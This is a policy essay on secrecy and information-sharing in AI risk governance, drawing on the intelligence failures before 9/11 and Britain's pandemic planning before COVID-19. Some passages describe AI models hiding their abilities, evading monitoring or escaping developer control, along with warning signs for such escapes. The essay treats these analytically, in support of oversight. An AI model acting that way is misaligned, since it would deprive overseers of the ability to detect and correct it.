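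The NSA had good reason to be cautious. Even a hint about the weak method could show a hostile intelligence service where to look, and encryption protects so much that a mistake would do serious damage. Without revealing the flaw, the agency advised people to list the encryption methods they use and to buy systems whose methods they can replace quickly. Someone who runs a hospital network can follow that advice without knowing what the companies found, but will find it harder to decide whether to spend this year's money on encryption or on something else.

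### The case for confining knowledge

The case for secrecy is clearest for information about weapons. Prompts that get past a model's safeguards can be sensitive, and so can a full set of test questions, because an outsider could learn from the questions which steps experts consider difficult. US rules on nuclear secrecy are stricter. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person does not work for any government.

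Officials also keep information secret to protect their sources. If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign laboratory has trained a dangerous model and publishes the model's exact test scores, the laboratory may work out who passed them on. The agency would then lose its source and any later warnings from it. This reason applies more to rivals' AI than to models built in California, because the government can ask the developers there directly.

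Companies also worry about leaks, because a developer that shows CAISI an unreleased model gives it details that competitors would pay for. If those details leaked, developers would share less, and the government cannot easily make them share more while testing remains voluntary. Confidentiality may therefore let a few officials learn more than they would if everything had to be published.

The last reason for secrecy is that people describe mistakes more honestly when they don't expect to read about them in a newspaper. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses in American aviation, removed the names and published the lessons. A similar system for AI incidents could protect an engineer who reports a frightening result. It would also need to publish the lessons, but the Super Intelligence Force has so far promised only that the government will receive the warnings.

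### The case against

Secrecy keeps outside experts from finding mistakes. Independent experts examined Anthropic's published encryption result within days, but did not do the same for the June jailbreak or the discovery behind the NSA's warning. Officials may have judged both correctly. But an agency can shut down a useful product by overestimating a danger, or leave millions of people exposed by underestimating it, and outsiders will not notice either mistake in time to help.

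Many of the people who could check are also ineligible for a security clearance, because the United States normally gives clearances only to citizens and AI research relies heavily on foreigners. Citizens can wait months for a clearance, and afterwards they may need permission to publish related work. An academic who studies how models deceive their overseers may reasonably decline a clearance to keep her freedom to write, and the government then loses her advice on the questions where it has the least experience.

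Legislators do not need security clearances to read classified material, but their aides do. A senator may read a classified assessment in a secure room, leave her notes there, and return to an office where nobody is cleared to discuss it with her. Closed briefings of Congress have caused the same problem. Busy legislators who cannot consult their staff or quote the evidence in debate have little reason to spend time on it.

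Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute make a more fundamental objection. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes measuring a risk from deciding how much of it society should accept, a distinction taken from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should supply the measurement and leave the decision to public institutions. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life, and anyone could read that number and argue that it was too high.

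AI has no such agreed number. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own judgments, using talk of an arms race and speculative existential dangers to justify lower standards for military AI. Many people who fear superintelligence would reject the claim about lower standards, since they want higher ones, and some want a ban. Their objection does not affect the argument about who decides what risk is acceptable. If officials suspend a model because its risk is unacceptable but do not say what risk they would accept, they have made a political choice that voters cannot see.

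The nuclear comparison is less exact than the paper suggests, because the American government kept a great deal about nuclear energy secret and sometimes misled people who lived near its test sites. Eventually, though, regulators argued in public about how safe a power station had to be, while bomb designs stayed secret. A government could similarly withhold the prompt that produces a pathogen but publish that a model can produce one, how sure the testers are, and what level of ability would lead officials to block a release.

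People have already given warnings of this kind without making the dangerous details public. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a briefing next to the White House. They held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and he said a chatbot had told him what to use. Newspapers have since described the briefing without listing the ingredients.

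Secrecy can also change which dangers officials think about. An official with access to secret reports on Chinese hackers and terrorist groups receives new evidence about them every week, but she gets no secret reports about a model's hidden goals, since most of that research is public or belongs to the companies. She may therefore come to think that human enemies are the only danger. The science advisers' study of "model control" could correct this if the force takes it seriously. This correction is needed more now that Trump has appointed an intelligence chief who talks first about the race.

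### When neither side has the whole picture

Knowledge of AI risk is also divided between government and industry. Companies know what their models can do and can see suspicious requests from users, but they lack the government's classified intelligence about which states and groups are trying to build weapons and where they have got stuck. Governments lack the companies' technical knowledge and user records. A company may therefore build careful defences against a lone amateur who wants to make a virus, but test much less for a chemical weapon that a terrorist group is actually trying to produce. An intelligence agency may follow that group without knowing that its members have spent weeks questioning a chatbot.

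One proposed remedy is a joint team whose members hold clearances and are also allowed to see company data. Anthropic has tried a limited version of this with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Government specialists tested Anthropic's models and told the company which signs indicate a dangerous nuclear conversation. Anthropic used those signs to build a filter without receiving any weapon designs. The method works well when experts already know what a dangerous answer looks like.

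A joint team also has drawbacks. User records contain private conversations, which a government could search for its critics as well as for bomb-makers. The team would include people whose companies sell AI to the government, and its secret discussions could give a few large firms influence hidden from smaller rivals and the public. An independent inspector with access to the team's files could limit both problems.

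Joint teams would also help less with loss of control, because no classified information explains how to align a superintelligence. If a model learns to hide its abilities, the company and the NSA may both be unaware of it. Wider publication would let more researchers work on the problem, but a precise account of how a model evaded one company's monitoring could help somebody defeat the same monitor. It might also teach later models to evade monitoring, since they learn from public text. Officials could release the general result first and the details later, so that a ministry or a university at least knows that the evasion happened.

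## The comparison with terrorism: what agencies knew before 11 September 2001

People compare AI with terrorism in different ways. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats AI as a tool that terrorists could use. It cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. It argues that a similar group guided by AI could make something far deadlier, such as an engineered virus. It discusses loss of control separately and calls it the least understood threat. Wasil and colleagues focus more on how counter-terrorism officials plan for attacks without knowing who will strike, when or how. They think governments could plan in the same way for an AI emergency, even one that nobody intended.

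The best-known example of agencies keeping knowledge to themselves comes from before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. The commission that investigated the attacks read secret files and questioned the president. It worked out what particular officials knew on particular days, which nobody can yet do for AI.

### Two hijackers the CIA already knew about

Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar were two of the five men who hijacked the plane that hit the Pentagon. In late 1999 the NSA intercepted communications that mentioned a Nawaf and a Khalid, and intelligence officers suspected that the two belonged to an "operational cadre". The NSA could have worked out Nawaf's surname from its own database. But it saw its job as answering requests from agencies such as the CIA, and nobody asked it to identify the men, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight*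 (2004).

In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he held an American visa. It did not tell the FBI, which investigates terrorism inside the United States, or put him on the State Department's watchlist. Mihdhar and Hazmi then flew to Bangkok, where the CIA lost them. On 14 January the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit told his superiors that officials were still tracking the group, and the next day the two men landed in Los Angeles.

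A cable about Hazmi's flight reached the CIA in March. Several people in the unit opened it but none acted, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*. By then, the officer who had handled the case was working on other things.

On 11 June 2001 CIA and FBI staff met in New York to discuss al-Qaeda's 2000 bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship. An FBI analyst showed the New York agents photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and they asked why anyone had followed the people in them. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's trip to Los Angeles, but he said nothing. He later explained that he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst had assumed that the CIA analyst would speak up if he knew anything. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

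The FBI learned what the CIA knew in late August, about 19 months after the CIA had found out about the visa. An FBI analyst on loan to the CIA had been reading the old cables in her free time at a colleague's request. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight and saw at once why it mattered. The next day, immigration officials told her that Mihdhar had re-entered the country in July.

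That left 20 days before the attacks. The request to find Mihdhar went to the New York office on 28 August, marked "routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. The agent who received it had never handled a counter-terrorism lead. On 11 September he asked the Los Angeles office for help.

The commission thought detaining the two men could have derailed the plot. It doubted that a watchlist alone would have done so, because neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda had already coped when other operatives could not enter the country.

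### The wall between intelligence and criminal cases

Some of the silence came from the law. Congress set up a special court in 1978 to oversee intelligence surveillance because the executive branch had abused its power to spy without warrants, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information*. To get a warrant from this court, investigators had to show that the target was an agent of a foreign power, but they did not need probable cause of a crime, as they would for an ordinary search.

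Officials feared that prosecutors would use the special court to get around the ordinary rules, so they limited contact between intelligence agents and prosecutors. People called this separation "the wall", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Counter-Terrorism Was a ‘Backwater’*. Grewe (2004) explained in *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing*, a study for the commission, that the FBI's legal tools depended on whether it classed a case as criminal or intelligence.

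Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures in 1995 partly to make the two sides share more information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fingers Point at an Intelligence ‘Wall’*. But agents came to believe that the procedures prohibited much more than they actually did. The Federation of American Scientists reported Grewe's finding that people "widely misunderstood and misapplied" them.

In August 2001 this confusion hampered the search for Mihdhar. An FBI agent investigating the Cole bombing read the request and wanted to help. The analyst who had written it told him that the wall barred criminal investigators from the search and that he had to destroy his copy. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". In fact he could have joined the search, because the Cole case already covered Mihdhar and the NSA had approved the release of its information.

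The wall does not explain why the CIA kept quiet in January 2000, since the 1995 procedures did not apply to CIA information. The USA Patriot Act and a court ruling dismantled the wall soon after the attacks, The Washington Times (2004) reported. Removing it dealt with the kind of problem the Cole investigator had met, but did not make anyone at the CIA responsible for telling the FBI.

### Warnings that reached the president

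Between January and September 2001, the President's Daily Brief, a secret summary for the president and a few senior officials, carried more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader. George Tenet, the CIA director, recalled that "the system was blinking red". President Bush asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States.

The CIA answered on 6 August with an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", the first that year about a possible attack on American soil. It mentioned signs of preparation for hijackings, recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York and about 70 FBI investigations, but gave no date or target. Bush told the commission that he had read it as a historical account and found the 70 investigations heartening. The CIA had repeated the FBI's figure, and nobody checked what those investigations were achieving.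 The National Security Council did not meet to discuss the article.

The attorney general and the head of the FBI, who were responsible for security at home, received a less sensitive bulletin instead of the president's brief. The next day's bulletin had the same title as the brief but left out the hijackings, the surveillance in New York and the 70 investigations.

Domestic agencies had also received warnings without instructions. On 5 July Richard Clarke, the White House counter-terrorism coordinator, gathered officials from immigration, customs, aviation and other services for a CIA briefing. Several recalled an order not to pass on what they heard, though a White House official remembered it differently. An immigration official asked for a summary to send to her field offices but never got one. Agencies working abroad knew what to do that summer, so they closed an embassy and moved ships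 out of port. The domestic agencies had no plan, and nobody told them to write one.

| Information | How far it got | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mihdhar's visa, January 2000 | The CIA | Nobody told the FBI |
| Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, March 2000 | The CIA | Nobody acted on the cable or passed it to the FBI |
| An FBI agent's memo from Phoenix about extremists at flight schools, July 2001 | FBI headquarters and the New York office | No manager at headquarters saw it before the attacks, and New York took no action |
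| Daily brief of 6 August 2001 | The president | He and his advisers took no further action |
| Arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist who was learning to fly a Boeing 747, August 2001 | The head of the CIA | He considered it an FBI case, and the FBI's acting director did not hear of it until 11 September |

Better information sharing would have helped with the visa and the flight, but it would have made little difference to the daily brief, which had already reached the president. In that case, somebody needed to ask the FBI what its 70 investigations had found and then tell airports or border officers what to change.

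### A failure of imagination

The commission identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, though it recognised that some people had foreseen the use of airliners as weapons. In 1999 aviation security analysts listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among their scenarios, but thought it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, then dropped it as unrealistic. Clarke said his concern about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence reports.

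The government did not routinely turn such ideas into precautions, although American intelligence had developed a method for doing so after Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Analysts imagine how an enemy might attack, list the likely warning signs, look for them and strengthen the defences. Applied to attacks using aircraft, the method could have identified extremists in flight schools as a sign to watch for. People who saw the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest as unrelated curiosities might then have been alarmed by them. In the commission's view, nobody had really tried the method on al-Qaeda.

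Specialists also disagreed about how large the threat was. A few months before the attacks, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine counter-terrorism around "catastrophic" attacks. Even Clarke, who was more worried than most, asked his superiors to imagine hundreds of deaths, not thousands. The intelligence agencies produced no formal national estimate of the terrorist danger between 1997 and the attacks. Such an estimate might have alerted Congress to the disagreement.

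The case therefore only partly supports the idea that only specialists understand a threat. Bush and his predecessor, Bill Clinton, both told the commission that they had understood bin Laden was dangerous. The commission doubted that they had grasped how many people he might kill, or how soon, but many specialists had the same difficulty. *Foresight—and Hindsight* also warns that events look clearer afterwards. Clarke told the commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one of tens of thousands, probably more.

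### Joint centres and a duty to share

The 9/11 Commission recommended a National Counterterrorism Center and a single head for the intelligence agencies. In December 2004 Congress passed a law providing for both. Jay Clayton, who now leads the Super Intelligence Force, heads the agencies as director of national intelligence.

At the centre, analysts from different agencies work together and can see one another's information. *How to do it?*, the commission's chapter on reorganising the government, explains why this is better than cooperation between agencies, in which one agency defines the problem and asks the others for help. In a joint team, people from several agencies define the problem together, so a CIA officer thinking about Malaysia sits beside an FBI officer who asks where the suspects went next.

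The commission also criticised the need-to-know culture. Agencies punished people for revealing too much but never for sharing too little, so officials who were unsure had an incentive to withhold information. The intelligence agencies later adopted a "responsibility to provide" and expected officials to make information available to colleagues who could use it.

These reforms made sharing easier, but analysts still had to recognise which information mattered. On Christmas Day 2009 a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him a month earlier, and the new centre had received the warning. President Barack Obama said afterwards that the government had failed to put together intelligence it already had.

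Britain set up its Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre at MI5's headquarters in 2003. Suzanne Raine, who led it from 2015 to 2017, told Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (*National security machinery*, 2021) that she had analysts from the education department, the border service and the National Crime Agency, who together could see that an organised crime problem was affecting schools. In her experience, joint units were almost always better than units from one department.

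The centre sets the national threat level for international terrorism, which the government has published since 2006. That year the government also first published CONTEST, its counter-terrorism strategy, which covers stopping attacks, preventing people from becoming terrorists, protecting likely targets and preparing for attacks that succeed. A stadium manager cannot read the secret intelligence but can find out how serious the threat is and what the government expects stadiums to do. Officials who run hospitals or power networks have no equivalent threat level or guidance for loss of control of AI.

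### The cost of wider access

Sharing information with more people also gives more people the chance to leak it. After 2001 the State Department let many users of a secret military network read its diplomatic cables. In 2010 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing material from Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. She had copied about 250,000 cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. The State Department then cut the network off from its cable database, so people who had used the cables properly also lost access.

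Officials disagreed about how much damage the leaks did. They embarrassed American diplomats and exposed some people who had spoken to them in confidence, but Robert Gates, the defense secretary, called the consequences for foreign policy "fairly modest".

Manning could reveal so much because she had access to whole databases. The commission had proposed that agencies separate the contents of a report from its sources and methods when they first write it, so that more people could safely read the contents. An institute that tests AI models could do the same, and keep the instructions for an attack off any network open to thousands of civil servants.

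The wall had also protected people from abuse of the intelligence agencies' powers. A government that removes such a barrier needs another way to stop officials from using those powers for ordinary prosecutions.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Terrorists mean to do harm, and an intelligence agency can watch for them recruiting, travelling, moving money and talking to one another. A developer who loses control of a model may have meant no harm, and nothing in the staff's phone calls would look suspicious.

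David Omand, a former British security and intelligence coordinator, told the parliamentary committee that a threat comes from a malign person who watches the defenders and adapts to them, whereas a hazard, such as a flood, involves no such person. Losing control of an AI system isn't clearly either one. It could begin as an accident and become more like a threat if the system learned to evade the people trying to stop it. Someone could also deliberately release an AI agent with orders to survive and spread, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, and the police could not stop the agent by finding and arresting that person.

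Officials also knew that al-Qaeda could carry out large attacks, because its supporters had bombed two American embassies in 1998 and the Cole in 2000. But that record was a poor guide to the scale of later attacks, since al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before 2001. AI's record is even shorter and consists mainly of laboratory tests and the breaches of 2026. Officials who judge future AI only by this record could also underestimate the harm it might cause, although the lack of a mass-casualty event is not evidence that one is coming.

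Before the attacks, the American government had much of the important information. A president could have ordered the CIA to give the FBI everything it had on Hazmi and Mihdhar. By contrast, companies hold many of the important facts about AI, so a joint centre of government agencies alone would lack them. Wasil and colleagues suggest ways to get these facts, including regular interviews with company employees, a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, and government inspectors who work inside the companies.

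Finally, the public can understand the threat of a bomb. In December 1999 a customs officer caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives into the United States from Canada, apparently to attack Los Angeles airport. His arrest was front-page news, and worried citizens swamped FBI offices with calls. For a few weeks, information about terrorism reached airport managers and local police who rarely saw any. The commission thought this publicity was at least as important to the response as the existing worry about computer failures at the millennium. Afterwards, counter-terrorism went back to being secret work done by specialists.

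The breach at Hugging Face also made headlines in July 2026, but most people would not know what to look for if another AI agent escaped. Cloud engineers and network administrators might, so a government that wanted a similar alert for AI could start by telling them what an escaped agent does and where to report one.

### Which lessons apply

Much of counter-terrorism is useful only against misuse, because informants, phone intercepts, watchlists and prosecutions all target people. Most of the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, such as tracking advanced chips and checking who uses a model, also target people. None of these would stop a law-abiding company from losing control of a system it trained on its own chips. Protecting a model's weights against theft helps with both misuse and loss of control, because a thief might run the model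 without its safeguards and then lose control of it.

The lessons about organisation apply to both. The commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each ordered tests while no doctor was in charge of the patient. An escaped AI agent would need one official to take charge from the first call, whether or not a criminal had released it. Officials also need to know in advance what they may tell one another, since some of the damage from the wall came from people misreading the rules. The same applies to company secrets. A tester who is unsure whether she may warn a health department will probably stay silent, as the CIA analyst did in New York.

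The method developed after Pearl Harbor also works without a human enemy. Analysts could ask how a model might escape its developer's control, and list signs such as unexplained use of computing power or a sudden drop in scores on dangerous tasks. They could then decide who must look for those signs and who must act on them. A model that learned to hide its abilities might defeat some of these checks, so analysts would also need signs the model could not alter, such as records kept by a separate cloud provider.

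Raine's evidence suggests a limit to the comparison with terrorism. She put terrorism among the bad things that will happen at some point, for which a government should monitor, warn and prepare. For an existential risk such as mass extinction, she argued, a government must instead have a plan to stop it from ever happening and measure its progress against that plan. Joint centres and threat levels would help a government deal with an AI agent that breaks into a company's network, which is the same kind of risk as terrorism. A superintelligence that nobody could stop would be an existential risk, because a government that waited for the first attack, as America did with al-Qaeda, might not be able to hold an inquiry afterwards.

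## The comparison with pandemics: plans and exercises before COVID-19

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that preventing human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and some scientists who study pandemics. Leaders from Meta did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organisers kept the statement short because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

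The statement compares only priorities, so signatories did not have to believe that extinction from AI was as likely as a pandemic, or that the same precautions would work. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, went further in the press release, saying that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that governments should set up institutions before AI caught them off guard too. He was right about the public, but governments had been preparing for pandemics for years. In 2017 the British prime minister, Theresa May, called pandemic flu the greatest risk the country faced. Britain was still not ready, despite having a strategy, expert committees and regular exercises.

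Officials never fully accepted the comparison between AI and pandemics. Governments focused on AI safety at international conferences in 2023 and 2024, then moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit of 2025. Brookings wrote that summer that policymakers were inclined to dismiss such fears as overblown. It approved of the shift because it considered other AI problems more urgent. Some journalists were suspicious from the start, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. British emergency planners have published a scenario for pandemics but not for loss of control of AI.

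### Exercise Cygnus and its unpublished report

In October 2016, more than 950 people rehearsed a flu pandemic in a three-day UK exercise called Cygnus. They came from 13 government departments, the health services, the devolved governments, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. The exercise started in the seventh week of an imagined outbreak that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 deaths, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024).

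At one point in the exercise, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country. The plan depended on his approval, and officials said the step would save more lives overall. He refused, and they later wrote new rules for such decisions.

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) drew 22 lessons and concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Organisations had planned separately, and the national plan was spread across a main strategy and at least eight other documents. Hospitals intended to move patients into social care to free beds, but nobody was sure that social care could take them.

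Officials marked the report "Official – Sensitive", the lowest British classification plus a warning to limit circulation. The public first read it in May 2020, when The Guardian published a leaked copy, according to BreakingNews.ie's *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals*. A week after the leak, Dodds (2020), in *Future handling of the report into Exercise Cygnus*, advised the health secretary on how to handle the report. The department had so far refused requests for it after "a balanced assessment of the public interest".

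Hancock (2020), by then the health secretary, published the Cygnus report on 20 October, four years after the exercise ended. A doctor and a journalist who had campaigned for its release complained that it was the same document The Guardian had printed and left out the full findings, according to Leigh Day's *Response To Announcement Of Publication Of Cygnus Report* (2020). Churchill (2021), a health minister, replied in *Exercise Cygnus* that it was the complete report. If the two versions did match, the department had withheld the report for five months after the newspaper printed it.

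The earlier secrecy did more harm. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report only after someone else went to court in 2020. Hallett found that the Royal College of Nursing and private care home companies had not been able to learn from it either. So the people who would have to look after patients discharged from hospital had not read the warning that care homes might be unable to cope.

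The American health department ran a comparable exercise, Crimson Contagion, in 2019. The scenario again involved a flu virus, this time from China, and the exercise revealed confusion about which federal agency was in charge. The New York Times disclosed the draft report in March 2020. Officials had finished the draft only a few months before COVID-19 appeared, so even prompt publication would have left little time to build anything, whereas Britain had three years.

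### Planning for the wrong pandemic

British officials based their plans on "reasonable worst-case scenarios". They had one for flu and a far smaller one for any other new infectious disease.

| Year of assessment | Deaths assumed in a flu pandemic | Deaths assumed from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023 more than 225,000 people in Britain had died with COVID-19. The small figures in the government's assessment came from SARS, which is also caused by a coronavirus and had infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 before health workers stopped it. The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised that an outbreak on that scale was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. The health department used the scenario but left out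 the caveat, so everyone who used the assessment was left with the false impression that only flu could cause a pandemic.

Planners made the first assumption worse by also expecting a pandemic to spread whatever they did. They therefore prepared to treat the sick and bury the dead, and had no system for testing and tracing large numbers of people. South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and afterwards built laboratories that could expand quickly. In January 2020 it could find and isolate cases within days. Hunt told the inquiry that Britain might have avoided its first lockdown if it had learned from countries like South Korea, according to BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*.

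Hunt, David Cameron and the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, were among the many witnesses who blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Two witnesses, one of them the head of the UK Health Security Agency, denied that it had damaged the country's preparations. Blaming groupthink is convenient for a former minister because it spreads responsibility across the whole group. Hallett accepted that groupthink was partly to blame, but she mainly blamed the people who led the responsible organisations.

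The way the government used its experts explains more. Scientific committees mostly answered the questions officials sent them. The vaccination committee could have advised on diseases other than flu, but its chairman could not recall the health department ever asking it to. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee for new respiratory viruses, assumed that other groups were discussing what hers was not. The NSA made a similar mistake before September 2001, when it waited for other agencies to ask who the hijackers were. An institute that tests AI models only for the dangers ministers ask about could make the same mistake.

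It was also hard to tell who was responsible for what. Lawyers at the inquiry called its charts of the system "spaghetti diagrams". Five kinds of organisation had health duties at the border, from the NHS to the agency for animal and plant health, and in 2017 no document described how they should work together. One committee covered respiratory viruses, another covered diseases that pass from animals to people, and nobody coordinated their advice between emergencies. Hallett recommended a single cabinet-level committee for emergencies that affect the whole country. She also wanted to stop having one department lead on each such emergency. Naming a lead department for loss of control of AI would be a start, but the health department was the named lead for pandemics and that was not enough.

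Publishing the Cygnus report would have given it thousands more readers, but it would not have corrected the assumption about flu, because Cygnus was a flu exercise. Exercise Alice, a smaller rehearsal in February 2016 for an outbreak of MERS, would have been more useful to share. Its participants discussed quarantine and the South Korean response. Councils did not hear of it until 2022, and the head of the Local Government Association said that knowing about quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

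The government's risk assessments also stated repeatedly between 2008 and 2019 that the health department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan but never received one, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. If people outside government had been able to ask for a copy, they might have discovered this years earlier. Outsiders can't check the register of AI risks either, because it is unpublished.

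Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, objected that her staff could not realistically have planned for several kinds of pandemic. Her objection is fair as far as money goes, but writing a second scenario costs little, and ministers would at least have seen what they were leaving out. Governments that study AI mainly as a weapon for criminals and hostile states may be making a similar choice. The flu plans did not transfer well to COVID-19, even though flu and coronaviruses both spread through the air and fill hospitals. Misuse of AI and loss of control over it have less in common than those diseases do, so plans for one may transfer even less well to the other.

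### Specialists who knew

Some people saw the danger before COVID-19. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a senior public health virologist, warned that SARS might return and that Britain needed laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds, which it could not improvise for each outbreak. The World Health Organization put SARS and MERS on its list of research priorities in 2017, and a year later added "Disease X", its name for an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic.

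Secrecy had little to do with why these warnings failed. The World Health Organization's lists were public. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to Cameron in October 2013 that officials used the risk assessment well for handling emergencies but inconsistently for preventing them. He raised the matter twice more in 2014, and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". His advice had already reached the prime minister, so sharing it more widely could have helped only by adding outside pressure.

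The American case looks much more like siloing. In March 2020 Reuters reported that the White House had ordered the health department to treat its top-level COVID-19 meetings as classified. Since mid-January, officials had held dozens of these meetings in a secure room to discuss subjects such as quarantines and travel restrictions. Staff without security clearances, including government experts, could not attend, according to the South China Morning Post's version of the report. Reuters relied on four unnamed officials, who said the National Security Council had given the order (KFF's *White House Ordered HHS To Classify Coronavirus Discussions, Excluding Experts*).

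One of the officials said "some very critical people" had been unable to go. Another had heard that the subject was classified "because it had to do with China", Common Dreams (2020) reported. *White House Removes Public Health Experts from Coronavirus Discussions* (Halpern, 2020) reported that the health secretary, Alex Azar, had objected.

The National Security Council's spokesman, John Ullyot, called the story "fake news". He said that the council and the health department had agreed in January to keep the meetings unclassified, according to The Washington Times (2020). The story had four sources, but they were anonymous, and Ullyot was defending his employer. Both accounts could be partly true if officials agreed to keep the meetings unclassified but held them in a secure room anyway.

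If the four officials were right, letting more people into the meetings would have solved this problem almost completely. The excluded experts worked for the government and knew about infectious disease, and most of what they needed to discuss was not inherently secret. They were apparently excluded just because the subject involved China. Much of American AI policy also involves China, so officials could easily exclude an engineer who understands a model's behaviour for the same reason.

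### Findings that nobody carried out

Ministers discussed Cygnus in February 2017, four months after the exercise. The exercise's main conclusion, that the country could not cope, is not in the record of the meeting. Ministers agreed to look at different kinds of pandemic, more radical ways to slow transmission, and asking non-essential workers to stay at home. Officials then set up a board to do this work but left all three out of its plan.

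The board was meant to finish in early 2018. In August 2017 Hammond was warning that the health department had not committed enough staff. In late 2018 the government moved its planners to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the board did not meet for a year. The committee of ministers that had created it never met again. Hancock had found the board's existence reassuring, but in June 2020, during the pandemic, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

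Exercise Alice produced 12 actions, including a test for MERS that laboratories could scale up and a briefing on South Korea. The actions were never assigned to anyone, and the briefing was never written. Even a short briefing by a junior official might have shown the department that other countries expected to stop a coronavirus, and so challenged the assumption behind the whole strategy.

Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, said Yellowhammer had made the government "match fit" by adding about 15,000 staff who could later work on the pandemic. Officials also learned about medical supply chains through Yellowhammer. But the Cygnus programme had missed its first deadline before most of its staff moved to Yellowhammer, so Brexit explains only part of the delay.

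In Britain, publicity might have reduced this kind of failure more than the other two. If MPs had read in 2017 that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic, they could have asked each year what had changed, and a minister would have had to defend stopping the work. Hallett recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and a plan of action within six, with exceptions for national security. She described secrecy only as a possible cause of the inaction. Publishing the findings would not have provided staff for the work, and Parliament was itself preoccupied with Brexit. Officials may also design easier exercises if they know the results will be published. Still, after three years of keeping the findings private, most of the lessons had not been fully implemented.

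### What pandemic planners have that AI planners lack

The best argument against the comparison is that pandemics are a known kind of event, while loss of control of AI has no comparable record. Hallett's list includes seven respiratory pandemics since 1889, or roughly one every 20 years. Scientists can measure how easily a virus spreads and how many of the people it infects die. They estimate that about 750,000 undiscovered viruses in mammals and birds could infect people.

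Health officials also know what to prepare. Contact tracing and isolation controlled SARS without a vaccine, a rapid test or an effective treatment. A laboratory that can process thousands of samples is useful against almost any virus. Every rich country already has doctors, hospitals and health agencies, and 196 countries have agreed to rules on reporting outbreaks. Nobody has a comparable list of precautions for superintelligence, so a government could spend a great deal on measures that turn out to be useless.

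False alarms also do damage. Swine flu killed 457 people in Britain in 2009 and 2010, by the official count, and the government never needed many of its stockpiles. Hallett warned that people who hear too many alarms stop believing them, and agreed with two of her experts that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for COVID-19. If that is true of a pandemic, for which there were seven precedents, it is a strong reason for caution about superintelligence, which is unprecedented.

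In some ways the comparison also makes AI look less preventable than it is. Viruses usually pass from animals to people by accident, whereas companies choose to build AI models and governments can forbid it. But the comparison may understate the possible harm, because humanity has recovered from every pandemic so far and the signatories of the 2023 statement were writing about extinction.

### What the comparison gets right

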